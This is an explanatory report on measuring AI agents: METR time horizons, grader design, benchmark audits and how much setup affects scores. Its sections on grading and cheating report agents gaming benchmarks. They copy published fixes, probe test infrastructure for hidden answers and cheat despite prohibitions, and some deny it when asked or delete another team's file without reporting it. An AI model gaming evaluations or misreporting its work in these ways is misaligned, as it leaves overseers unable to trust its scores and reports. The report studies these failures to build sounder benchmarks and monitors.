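METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, even when it comes from one or two successful attempts or from an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis with public code, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons' confidence intervals became 14% wider.

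Random errors do little harm because they partly cancel over many tasks, but a systematic error is more serious. If METR's contractors were all fast or all slow by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5's 214-minute horizon could then be 93 minutes or more than eight hours.

An error like this doesn't change the doubling time, because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 adds the same amount to every logarithm, which raises the trend line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at 131 days per doubling. That is a fairly small error when forecasting the date agents will reach a given horizon, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether an agent can be trusted with an eight-hour job today.

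METR also leaves out people who failed when it estimates how long a task takes. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after six, METR's figure is three hours, although the task would take a typical contractor longer. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47%. METR's times are probably still too long for experts who already know the code, because the contractors were unfamiliar with each project.

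ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias in the doubling time that can be checked only with METR's unpublished data. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, who would have finished them faster than the people who did the easy tasks. It would then have underestimated how fast horizons are growing. For example, if a tenfold increase in METR's task lengths would have been a 15-fold increase had the same people attempted every task, the doubling time would fall from 131 days to about 111.

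A stable doubling time in past data doesn't establish how growth will continue. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that several kinds of growth fit the same points. METR replies that an exponential curve fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects an S-shaped trend because growth shows no sign of slowing, and because small differences in the early part of such a curve lead to very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling from the data, but it isn't evidence that growth has no ceiling.

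### Is every tenfold increase the same size?

METR's formula assumes that a tenfold increase in human time always makes tasks harder for agents by the same amount, whether it is from 3 minutes to 30 or from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 26 models and all 228 tasks. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a spline, which is a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and let the data decide its shape:

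ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂(t))

All the models share the function f, so it converts human time to difficulty for AI. It turned out to be nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere.

In the flat stretch, tasks that take humans longer are not much harder for an agent. With β at 0.7, METR's formula gives an agent with a 50% chance on 3-minute tasks only a 9% chance on 30-minute tasks. If f is nearly flat over that range, the agent's chance on the 30-minute tasks isn't far below 50%. A small gain in ability can therefore raise an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain.

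This mostly affects the older part of the graph. The GPT-4 versions had horizons of about four minutes, so the graph overstates some of the growth just after them. In this range, a slight change in measured ability changes the horizon a lot, which may also help explain why a revised set of tasks could cut one version's horizon by more than half. Above 30 minutes the straight line works well, which supports METR's method for the agents of 2025. The suite had hardly any tasks that take several days, so the data cannot show whether the line stays straight at that length.

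Nguyen and Fithian also built a fuller statistical model that gives every task its own difficulty, so two 20-minute tasks can differ, and accounts for repeated runs tending to end the same way. Their methods predicted held-out results better than a baseline in which all agents share one value of β. That baseline beat METR's original formula on 11 of 12 measures. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They advise publishing the conversion curve beside the horizons, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks, so that readers can see where human time is a poor measure of difficulty.

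METR (2026) had already acknowledged, in a January note on the method's limitations, that some kind of spline would be better than the logistic curve. It kept the logistic curve partly so that people could easily understand the method. METR had also tried fitting a separate spline for each model, but these predicted no better than the baseline. Nguyen and Fithian think their spline did better because all the models share it.

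### Why the 80% horizon is weaker still

Someone who needs dependable work might prefer the 80% horizon, but METR doesn't measure it separately. The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, α and β, so an agent that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, according to METR's note.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, is replaced by a new version that does equally well on short tasks but solves more of the 8-hour and 16-hour ones. The curve must flatten to fit the new successes. If β falls to 0.5 and the 50% horizon rises to 150 minutes, the 80% horizon drops to 22 minutes, even though the agent hasn't become worse at anything.

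*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten because its curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. An agent might have an 80% chance on a typical 30-minute task but a much lower average over all 30-minute tasks.

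A comment under *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* replies that METR's curve already includes this effect, because METR fits the curve to results from all its tasks without giving each task its own difficulty. If the agent always fails some 30-minute tasks, those failures lower the fitted success rate at 30 minutes and flatten the curve. The reply is convincing on the definition, because Nguyen and Fithian also define the horizon by the average over tasks of a given length. The tenfold correction seems to apply only to statistical models that estimate each task's difficulty separately and then have to average over it. The 80% horizon could still be wrong for other reasons, such as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where many 80% horizons lay in 2025.

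Even a tenfold error would matter less for forecasts than for present use. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or about a year of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. This agrees with the post's estimate that the correction shifts timelines by at most about a year.

### Is a month of work one task?

Very long tasks pose another problem for the method, and more careful timing wouldn't solve it. METR counts work as one long task only if people can't easily split it up, and Cotra argues that such tasks become rare as work gets longer.

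Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test. A simple browser game takes about a day to write and is a little easier to split, but the game logic, graphics and controls keep affecting one another, so one person working straight through is probably fastest. A month-long project is much easier to split. One developer can build the checkout page of an online shop while another builds the inventory screen, using a design document to keep the two consistent. Projects that take years of labour nearly always consist of smaller milestones. Cotra suggests that a mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year may be doing a real year-long task, but that most large software projects are more like bundles of weeks-long tasks.

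If this is right, an agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on a project of any size. Some agents would plan and assign the work, others would do the pieces, and written records would replace any one worker's memory. By March 2026, agents had written a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra thinks their horizon on such precisely specified software already exceeded 100 hours, compared with the 12 hours measured on METR's suite.

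A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need. Team time and solo time were nearly the same for the tasks in METR's older suite, which ran from one second to perhaps 20 hours. For longer tasks, the two can differ greatly. A program might take one person 1,000 hours and a team 60. If team time is the better guide to difficulty, an agent that progresses from 20 to 60 team hours has improved by 1.6 doublings. On METR's scale of solo time, its horizon might go from 20 hours to 1,000, which is 5.6 doublings, so the graph would rise steeply even though the agent was improving at its usual pace.

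Cotra doubts that dividing up the work will fully succeed. People benefit from understanding the whole project they are working on, and a list of tickets can't convey that understanding. Splitting a six-month project into pieces that workers could complete without it might itself take two months, and the planning would then be the hard part that can't be divided.

Splitting a job also makes high reliability more important. Suppose a month's work consists of 20 eight-hour parts and an agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right. It completes all 20 only 12% of the time. If someone can identify the failed parts and the agent retries each one once with the same chance of success, this rises to 82%. The gain will be smaller when the agent fails a part for the same reason every time, which METR's repeated runs suggest is common. There is no gain if whoever checks the work can't tell a finished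 part from one that only looks finished.

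## How can a grader tell whether a long task was really done?

No single type of grader can reliably tell whether a long task was done. Checks on the final state accept any route to the right result, but they can't detect when an agent looked up the answer. Audits in 2025 and 2026 found that many of these checks also fail correct work or pass unfinished work. Checkpoints, models that read the trajectory, and human experts each avoid some of these errors but introduce others.

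### Four ways to grade

Suppose an agent has to refund a customer who paid twice, correct the invoice and tell the customer. The easiest grader to run is a script that compares the final database with the expected one. It doesn't check the agent's route, so an agent that corrects the invoice first scores the same as one that starts with the refund. But the script accepts only the end states its designers wrote down. If the customer asks for credit towards next month's bill instead, and company policy allows it, an agent can fail for correctly giving that credit.

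Scripts can also miss damage outside the records they check. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a safety test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A script that measured only free space would have passed the run.

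Checkpoints award partial credit for each part of a task. In ProgramBench, a benchmark from Meta, the agent receives a compiled program that it can run but not read, and has up to six hours to write new code that behaves the same way. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the score is the share of behavioural tests that the new program passes, and a task counts as resolved only if the program passes them all. Partial credit helps on tasks that agents rarely finish, but it can also give a useless result a high score. For example, a rebuilt database program that sometimes loses data could still pass 95% of its tests.

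Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of larger coding jobs, handles this problem with blocking criteria. Each solution earns a weighted score on a list of requirements, but it gets zero if it fails any blocking requirement.

Checkpoints partway through a task are riskier because they assume the agent will take a particular route. One of Khanal and colleagues' tasks, described earlier, gives a quarter of the credit for diagnosing why a program queries its database too often. An agent that replaced the whole faulty module could fix the program without diagnosing the problem. Checkpoints that depend on each other can also count one mistake several times, as they did when Claude Opus 4.6 created the wrong type of customer in SaaS-Bench.

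A model grader that reads the trajectory can credit solutions that nobody listed in advance, and it can see how the agent reached its result. But its mistakes are harder to predict than a script's, and it reads the agent's own account of the work, which may be false. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

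Human experts can judge qualities that nobody has turned into a test, such as whether a report is persuasive. In GDPval, which OpenAI recommends as an example, professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each result as a whole. But expert grading can take a lot of time. Telling apart two agents that differ by two points on SWE-bench Verified would mean grading about 9,000 patches, from nine runs of each agent. At half an hour per patch, that would take an engineer 4,500 hours. Experts who see only the finished work also can't tell whether the agent solved the problem or copied a published answer, since a copied answer is usually a good one.

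### Scoring steps against a reference path

On long tasks, scoring runs by how closely their steps match one recorded good run fails a lot of good work. If a task has six steps that can come in any order, there are 720 correct sequences, and a grader that accepts only the recorded one rejects the other 719. Rabanser and colleagues found that real agents do vary the order of their steps.

Giving credit for each matching step, regardless of order, only partly solves the problem. In the requests repair, the agent's code behaves identically to the maintainers' version, but the agent would lose credit for not calling the same helper function. An agent that found a shortcut saving ten steps would also be marked as missing those steps, even though it did better than the person who recorded the path.

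Some steps matter in themselves. For example, an airline may require its staff to confirm a caller's identity before changing a booking. A grader can check that the agent did this before its first change, without prescribing the other steps. It can check for forbidden actions, such as opening the answer key, in the same way.

### The agent that did nothing

Some graders fail in much simpler ways. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that returns empty responses through τ-bench's airline tasks. It passed 38% of them, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench came out, passed 35%.

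The do-nothing agent succeeded because some of the tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should refuse to do. The database should then stay unchanged, as it also would if the agent never looked up the ticket or read the rules. A score below 38% on these tasks was therefore no evidence of skill, and nobody could have known that from the scores alone.

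Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions a benchmark must meet. A benchmark has **task validity** if agents can solve a task if and only if they have the ability the task is meant to test. It has **outcome validity** if the grader passes a run exactly when the agent has done the task. The τ-bench problem is a failure of task validity, because an agent could pass without knowing anything about airline tickets.

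The researchers studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and turned the lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its advice on outcome validity depends on the type of grader:

| Grader | What the checklist asks for |
|---|---|
| Matching text | Accept equivalent wording, notice words such as "not", and give no credit for listing every possible answer |
| Comparing the final state | Include every end state that success can produce, and check records that the agent should have left alone |
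| Running tests | Have people verify the tests, measure how much of the code they exercise, and prevent random failures |
| Comparing outputs on generated inputs | Cover edge cases, and choose inputs that can expose a mistake |
| A model as judge | Measure its accuracy, its consistency and its agreement with people, and make it hard to manipulate |

The fourth row is based on a real failure in KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast routines for graphics chips. It checks each routine by comparing its output with a correct routine's. One routine, relu, returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero passes. Zhu and colleagues estimate that weak test inputs led KernelBench to overstate agents' success at writing correct routines by 31 percentage points.

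They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. Errors in matching text raised scores on WebArena, a test of web browsing, by 5.2%. They also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests agents on cyberattacks, while it was still in development, and this reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points.

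Two of the easiest checks are to confirm that the grader fails an agent that does nothing and passes a reference solution. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the second check when they had an agent create benchmarks. Their software ran the agent's reference solution through each grader and rejected the benchmark if the solution scored below 90%. A model reviewer then looked for faults that can't be detected from scores. In one case it found that the evidence files supplied with the tasks revealed the answers. Solvers had scored close to the maximum, which would also have happened if the tasks had been easy.

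*Automating ML for Science* is a newer study that applied the checklist. The agent that improves a scientific model cannot access the final test data. A separate agent calculates the score with standard code, and a third reads each trajectory for signs of gaming. The researchers compared the third agent's verdicts with human judgments before relying on them. They say the main remaining gap is the lack of results from a human researcher.

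### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

As models improved, the errors in SWE-bench Verified mattered more. The top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

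They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required a detail that a correct repair doesn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, but the task description never mentioned that name, so a working repair that used a different one failed.

In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description never mentioned. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one fault in a function, but the tests came from a human repair that fixed three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed on the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

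These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%, and the best agent had already scored 80.9%. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3, a strong model, kept failing, so the audit doesn't show that 59% of the whole benchmark is flawed. That selection also left out tasks that o3 always passed, so the audit couldn't find tests that are too easy to pass. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yu and colleagues, which found that agents had passed 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks with incorrect patches.

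Human review had not prevented any of this. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks and kept fewer than a third.

The audit also found contamination, meaning models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the human-written repair or exact details of the task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change and the file and method it belonged to, and quoted the comment beside it word for word.

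Contamination can help an agent pass a flawed test, because an agent that remembers the original repair can meet a hidden requirement that it couldn't have learned from the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called edit_only that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the gain of the previous six months.

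SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI had recommended, lasted five months. In July 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with investigator agents judged 200 of these broken, while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete repairs pass. Engineers saw this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged, so the estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken could be too low.

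Agents sometimes pass broken tasks. If 27% of the tasks are broken and the best model passes 80%, the broken tasks it passes must make up at least 8% of the benchmark. By the engineers' count, the minimum is 14%. An agent can pass a broken task because the tests are weak, because it guesses the hidden requirement, or because it has found the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after catching models copying solutions from the projects' histories. A successor, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), appeared in October with a subtitle that describes it as cleaner and harder to game.

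### Passing without doing the task

Copying the solution is an example of **reward hacking**, which means satisfying the grader without doing the intended task. Other forms include fabricating results, altering the grading code and reporting only the favourable outcomes. A grader that checks only the final state can't detect most of these, because a genuine success and a hack can leave identical files. Li and colleagues define reward hacking by how the agent obtained its score, so only the trajectory can show whether a run contains it.

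The clearest measurement of the effect on a benchmark comes from *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 challenges from Cybench. In each challenge, the agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof that it got in. The models attempted every challenge under three prompts, and Kouremetis had all 1,518 trajectories audited.

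The agents passed 41.5% of the time under the baseline prompt, which didn't restrict their methods. They cheated in 37.1% of those passes, by searching the web for published solutions or looking for the hidden text in the test's own infrastructure. Without the passes that involved cheating, the average fell to 26.1%, which Kouremetis calls the solve rate. Only one model never cheated, and some models' pass rates were up to five times their solve rates.

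Earlier audits had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by NIST, the US standards agency, that found it in 0.3% of Cybench logs, and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The setup may explain some of the difference, because Dreadnode's agents had web search and the baseline prompt didn't forbid looking up solutions. The benchmark is meant to measure skill at breaking into software, and 41.5% is the wrong figure for that even if, as one could reasonably argue, using an available tool isn't cheating.

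Explicitly prohibiting cheating reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis's strictest prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. Agents cheated or tried to cheat in 8.5% of runs under that prompt, down from 33.0%. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more under the prompts meant to prevent it. The agents also shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure. Prohibition worked better in Li and colleagues' machine-learning tasks, where agents rarely cheated once the instructions explicitly forbade it.

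Some agents look for a leaked answer even when there isn't one. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models problems they had not seen before, in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find them, and when one kind of search failed, the models tried others. Most of the attempts came on the hardest problems. If the same pattern holds where answers do leak, cheating inflates scores most on the hardest tasks, which matter most for judging whether agents have gained new abilities.

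Gui argues that models learn this habit in training, when they earn rewards in software environments that leak the answer. An incident at the AI company Poolside fits this explanation. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that a model's SWE-Bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend during training, to about 64%. That score would have topped the leaderboard, but no other benchmark showed a similar jump. The project histories supplied with the tasks still contained the later fixes, and the model had learned to use them.

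Rates of cheating now differ widely between models. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Two of Google's November models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. Faisal reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, and that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The low rates suggest that more capable models don't have to cheat more. The tracker's rates can't be used to correct scores on another benchmark, though, because an agent's behaviour depends on what shortcuts a task offers and what the prompt allows.

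Two projects detect cheating without a judge by setting traps. *ImpossibleBench* changes the tests in coding tasks to contradict the instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass reveals an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in command-line tasks and uses software to record when an agent takes one. Both methods reliably count the exploits they are designed to catch but miss any other kind, so the true rate of cheating may be higher.

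### Can a model find the cheating in the log?

If the evidence is in the trajectory, a natural way to find it is to have another model, called a monitor, read the trajectory. Li and colleagues tested this with HackBench, a set of 169 trajectories from agents doing machine-learning research, all of which contain reward hacking. The monitor has to identify the commands that are part of the hack. The median trajectory is 1.06 million characters long and contains 264 commands, only one of which is part of the hack.

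Agents had produced 41 of the hacks on their own, but these covered too few types, so the researchers also inserted hacks into 128 other logs. A model added the offending commands and changed any later output they would have affected, so that the log stayed consistent. Two other models checked every edited log, and the researchers settled the models' disagreements.

The score combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of flagged commands that really were part of the hack, and recall (R) is the share of the hack's commands that the monitor flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean:

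F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a log has one offending command and the monitor flags it along with one innocent command, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%. The researchers calculated all three figures for each log and then averaged them, so the average F1 scores below don't exactly match what you would get from the average precision and recall.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
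| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7% | 54.6% | 52.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

A score of 65% is still useful. To rescore a benchmark, a tester only needs to know whether a run involved cheating, which is easier than identifying the exact commands. And if a monitor flags the right command along with one wrong one, a human reviewer doesn't have to read the other 262.

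However, HackBench may make monitors look better than they are, for two reasons. First, the researchers found candidates for the natural hacks by having GPT-5.6 Sol screen the logs, so the set contains no natural hack that this model missed. Second, every log contains a hack, so the test can't measure how often a monitor would flag an agent that did nothing wrong. Suppose agents cheat in 50 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor catches 73% of these but also flags 5% of the other 950. It would flag about 37 runs correctly and 48 wrongly, so most of the flagged runs would involve no cheating.

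Monitoring can produce false accusations because legitimate actions can look like cheating. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an agent that changes which tests run under certain conditions. The agent may be trying to skip a test it would fail, or making an ordinary adjustment for a system on which the test can't work. Telling the difference requires understanding the project.

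Logs also often don't show whether reward hacking affected the score. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 trajectories (69%), with more than one separate episode in 80 of them, but ordinary logs could almost never establish that an attempt had reached the score calculation. To find that out, testers have to record what happens inside the grader during the run.

For these reasons, careful audits combine several methods. In Dreadnode's audit, a model first read each log in full. A program then searched for known signs of cheating, the model looked again wherever the two disagreed, and a person settled the remaining cases. Screening a log in smaller parts may also help. When Li and colleagues compared ways of screening logs for natural hacks, the configuration that found the most hacks split each log into eight parts.

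### Closing the shortcuts beforehand

Testers can avoid some of this investigation by making graders harder to fool. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build on their own earlier work, treats all code from the agent as a possible attack. The grader rebuilds the program from the agent's source files and runs it without permission to read the expected answers or write the score. Some tests are public, so the grader also runs altered versions whose answers the agent can't have seen. During development, the designers tested their graders with submissions meant to earn credit without doing the work.

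A stricter grader can also reject good work, as SWE-bench Verified's narrow tests did. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an automated process that guards against this. Agents search for exploits, the system uses the successful exploits to repair the grader, and after each repair it checks that an agent can still pass by doing the task properly.

Li and colleagues point out that even when a secure grader runs on separate data in a separate environment, an agent may be able to infer how the score is calculated and tailor its work to that measure. For example, an agent that knows a test set contains equal numbers of each category can force its predictions to match those proportions.

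### What to do with a cheated pass

When an audit finds cheating, testers can count the affected passes as failures, leave them out, or run the tasks again with the shortcut blocked. The choice can change a score by more than 40 percentage points.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works at the coding-tool company Cursor, used an auditing agent to read 731 SWE-Bench Pro trajectories from Claude Opus 4.8 Max without being told which runs had passed. The model scored 87.1%, but in 63% of the passes it had found the known fix, usually on the public web and sometimes in the project's history. For comparison, Jain then removed the history, blocked nearly all network access and reran the benchmark.

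For every 1,000 tasks, these results mean 129 failures and 871 passes, of which 549 used the known repair and 322 did not. Counting the 549 as failures gives a pass rate of 32% (322/1,000), and leaving them out gives 71% (322/451). The same calculation for Dreadnode's baseline runs appears alongside.

| Treatment of cheated passes | Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro | Average of 22 models on Cybench |
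|---|---|---|
| Count as passes | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Count as failures | 32% | 26.1% |
| Leave out | 71% | 31% |
| Run again with shortcuts blocked | 73.0% | not measured |

Counting cheated passes as failures is reasonable for discouraging cheating or reporting how often an agent succeeds by acceptable means. But it is a poor estimate of ability, because an agent that looks up an answer might have solved the problem anyway. With the shortcuts blocked, Claude Opus 4.8 solved about 74% of the tasks on which it had previously used the known repair, assuming the block did not affect its results on the other tasks. Dreadnode's solve rate of 26.1% is also a minimum for what the models could do without cheating.

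Leaving out cheated passes works well only if those tasks are about as hard as the rest. That seems to have been true in Jain's test, where the result was within two points of the rerun. If agents cheat mostly on hard problems, as Gui found, leaving those out makes the remaining set easier and the score too high. Excluding tasks also gives each agent a different set, so testers can no longer compare agents fairly task by task.

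Testers also have to decide what to do with runs in which an agent cheated but still failed. Dreadnode's agents cheated or tried to in 33.0% of baseline runs. Leaving out all of those runs, whether they passed or failed, gives a pass rate of 39% (26.1/67.0), almost as high as the original 41.5%.

A rerun in a sealed environment gives the most direct estimate of unaided ability, but it costs as much as the original test and can also block legitimate work. The requests agent, for example, could not have checked its fix there the way it did. Part of the 14-point drop for Claude Opus 4.8 may therefore come from losing access to tools.

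Blocking shortcuts can also change which agent scores higher. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark that covers several programming languages, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points in the open environment but lost to it by 4.5 points in the sealed one.

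## How much of a score comes from the test setup, and can others reproduce it?

Changing the test setup can move an agent's score by several percentage points even when the model stays the same, and one fault in testing software cut scores by more than 50 points. A score therefore measures the combination of model, scaffold, budget (the tokens, time and attempts the agent gets) and infrastructure (the machines and software that run the test). Outsiders can rarely reproduce a published score exactly, because companies withdraw or alter models, websites change, and many announcements leave out important settings.

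### Swapping the scaffold

The earlier SWE-agent results showed that a better scaffold can raise a model's score, and scores on current leaderboards still differ between scaffolds. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Claude Fable 5 at 83.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.5% in a scaffold called Terminus 2, each plus or minus 2.3 points.

Luck could explain much of that gap. Most studies that compare scaffolds can't rule it out, because they run each combination of model and scaffold only once or twice. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. Two of the scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full coding products with long system prompts. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line.

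On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. No scaffold was best for every model. In runs of four of the models on most of the remaining tasks, Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

For some models, the choice of scaffold did affect the score. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, probably because some of the model's replies hit a length limit and OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. The difference in cost also depended on the model. The most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another.

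Other researchers have reported much larger effects. Liu and Han cite a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which the scores of five scaffolds running the same model spanned 27.4 points. But one of those scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so a wide spread can reflect how carefully the testers connected each scaffold.

### Tokens, time and repeated attempts

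An agent that runs out of time or tokens usually fails the task, so a tight budget lowers the scores of slow or wordy models most. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task an eight-hour limit, and leading models now rarely run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or reached its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The benchmark's maintainers think a setting that allows 128,000 output tokens might have helped, but they had not turned it on.

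Developers can also run several attempts in parallel and submit the one that a test or another model rates highest. If the selector finds a successful attempt with probability s whenever there is one, the expected score is

score = s × pass@k

DeepSWE-preview had a pass@5 of 52.9%. If a selector picked a correct attempt in 80% of the tasks where there was one, the score would be 42%, almost eight points above the model's pass@1, at no less than five times the cost. A reader who didn't know about the extra attempts could mistake the gain for a better model.

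*AI Agents That Matter* demonstrated the problem in 2024 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One simple method reran GPT-4 whenever its code failed the example tests, raising the temperature slightly each time. This method was about as accurate as the best of three elaborate agent designs. Two of these cost over 50% more than the simple method, and the third cost over 50 times as much. The researchers concluded that testers must control for cost even if they care only about finding better designs, because retrying raises accuracy without any new idea.

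### Memory and processor limits

Engineers at Anthropic noticed that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that machine errors were stopping as many as 6% of tasks. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to how Anthropic's system and the leaderboard's system enforced limits on memory and processing power. The benchmark recommends an amount of each for every task. Anthropic's system stopped a run as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

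The engineers then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of runs under strict enforcement to 2.1% when agents could use three times the recommended resources. The score barely changed between those two settings, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Above three times the recommended amount, the extra resources began to make the tasks easier. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost four, so fewer crashes can't account for the whole gain. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than at the strictest setting.

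In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing several large data-science libraries. Under a strict memory limit, this uses up the memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics using Python's built-in functions and stay within the limit. A strict limit therefore favors agents that use little memory, while a generous one also lets heavier methods succeed.

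The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher maximum. It also advises readers to distrust leads under three points unless the setups are documented and match. Infrastructure differences add to the sampling error described earlier, so ordinary confidence intervals don't cover them.

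### METR's move to new software

METR had a similar problem when it replaced Vivaria, the testing software it built in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on its original tasks using both tools.

| Model | 50% horizon with Vivaria | 50% horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
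| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

METR compared the results task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria. It suspects that Vivaria's prompts and scaffold suited those two models slightly better. The other three models showed no significant difference, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third. A horizon can therefore change a lot because of score differences too small to distinguish from chance.

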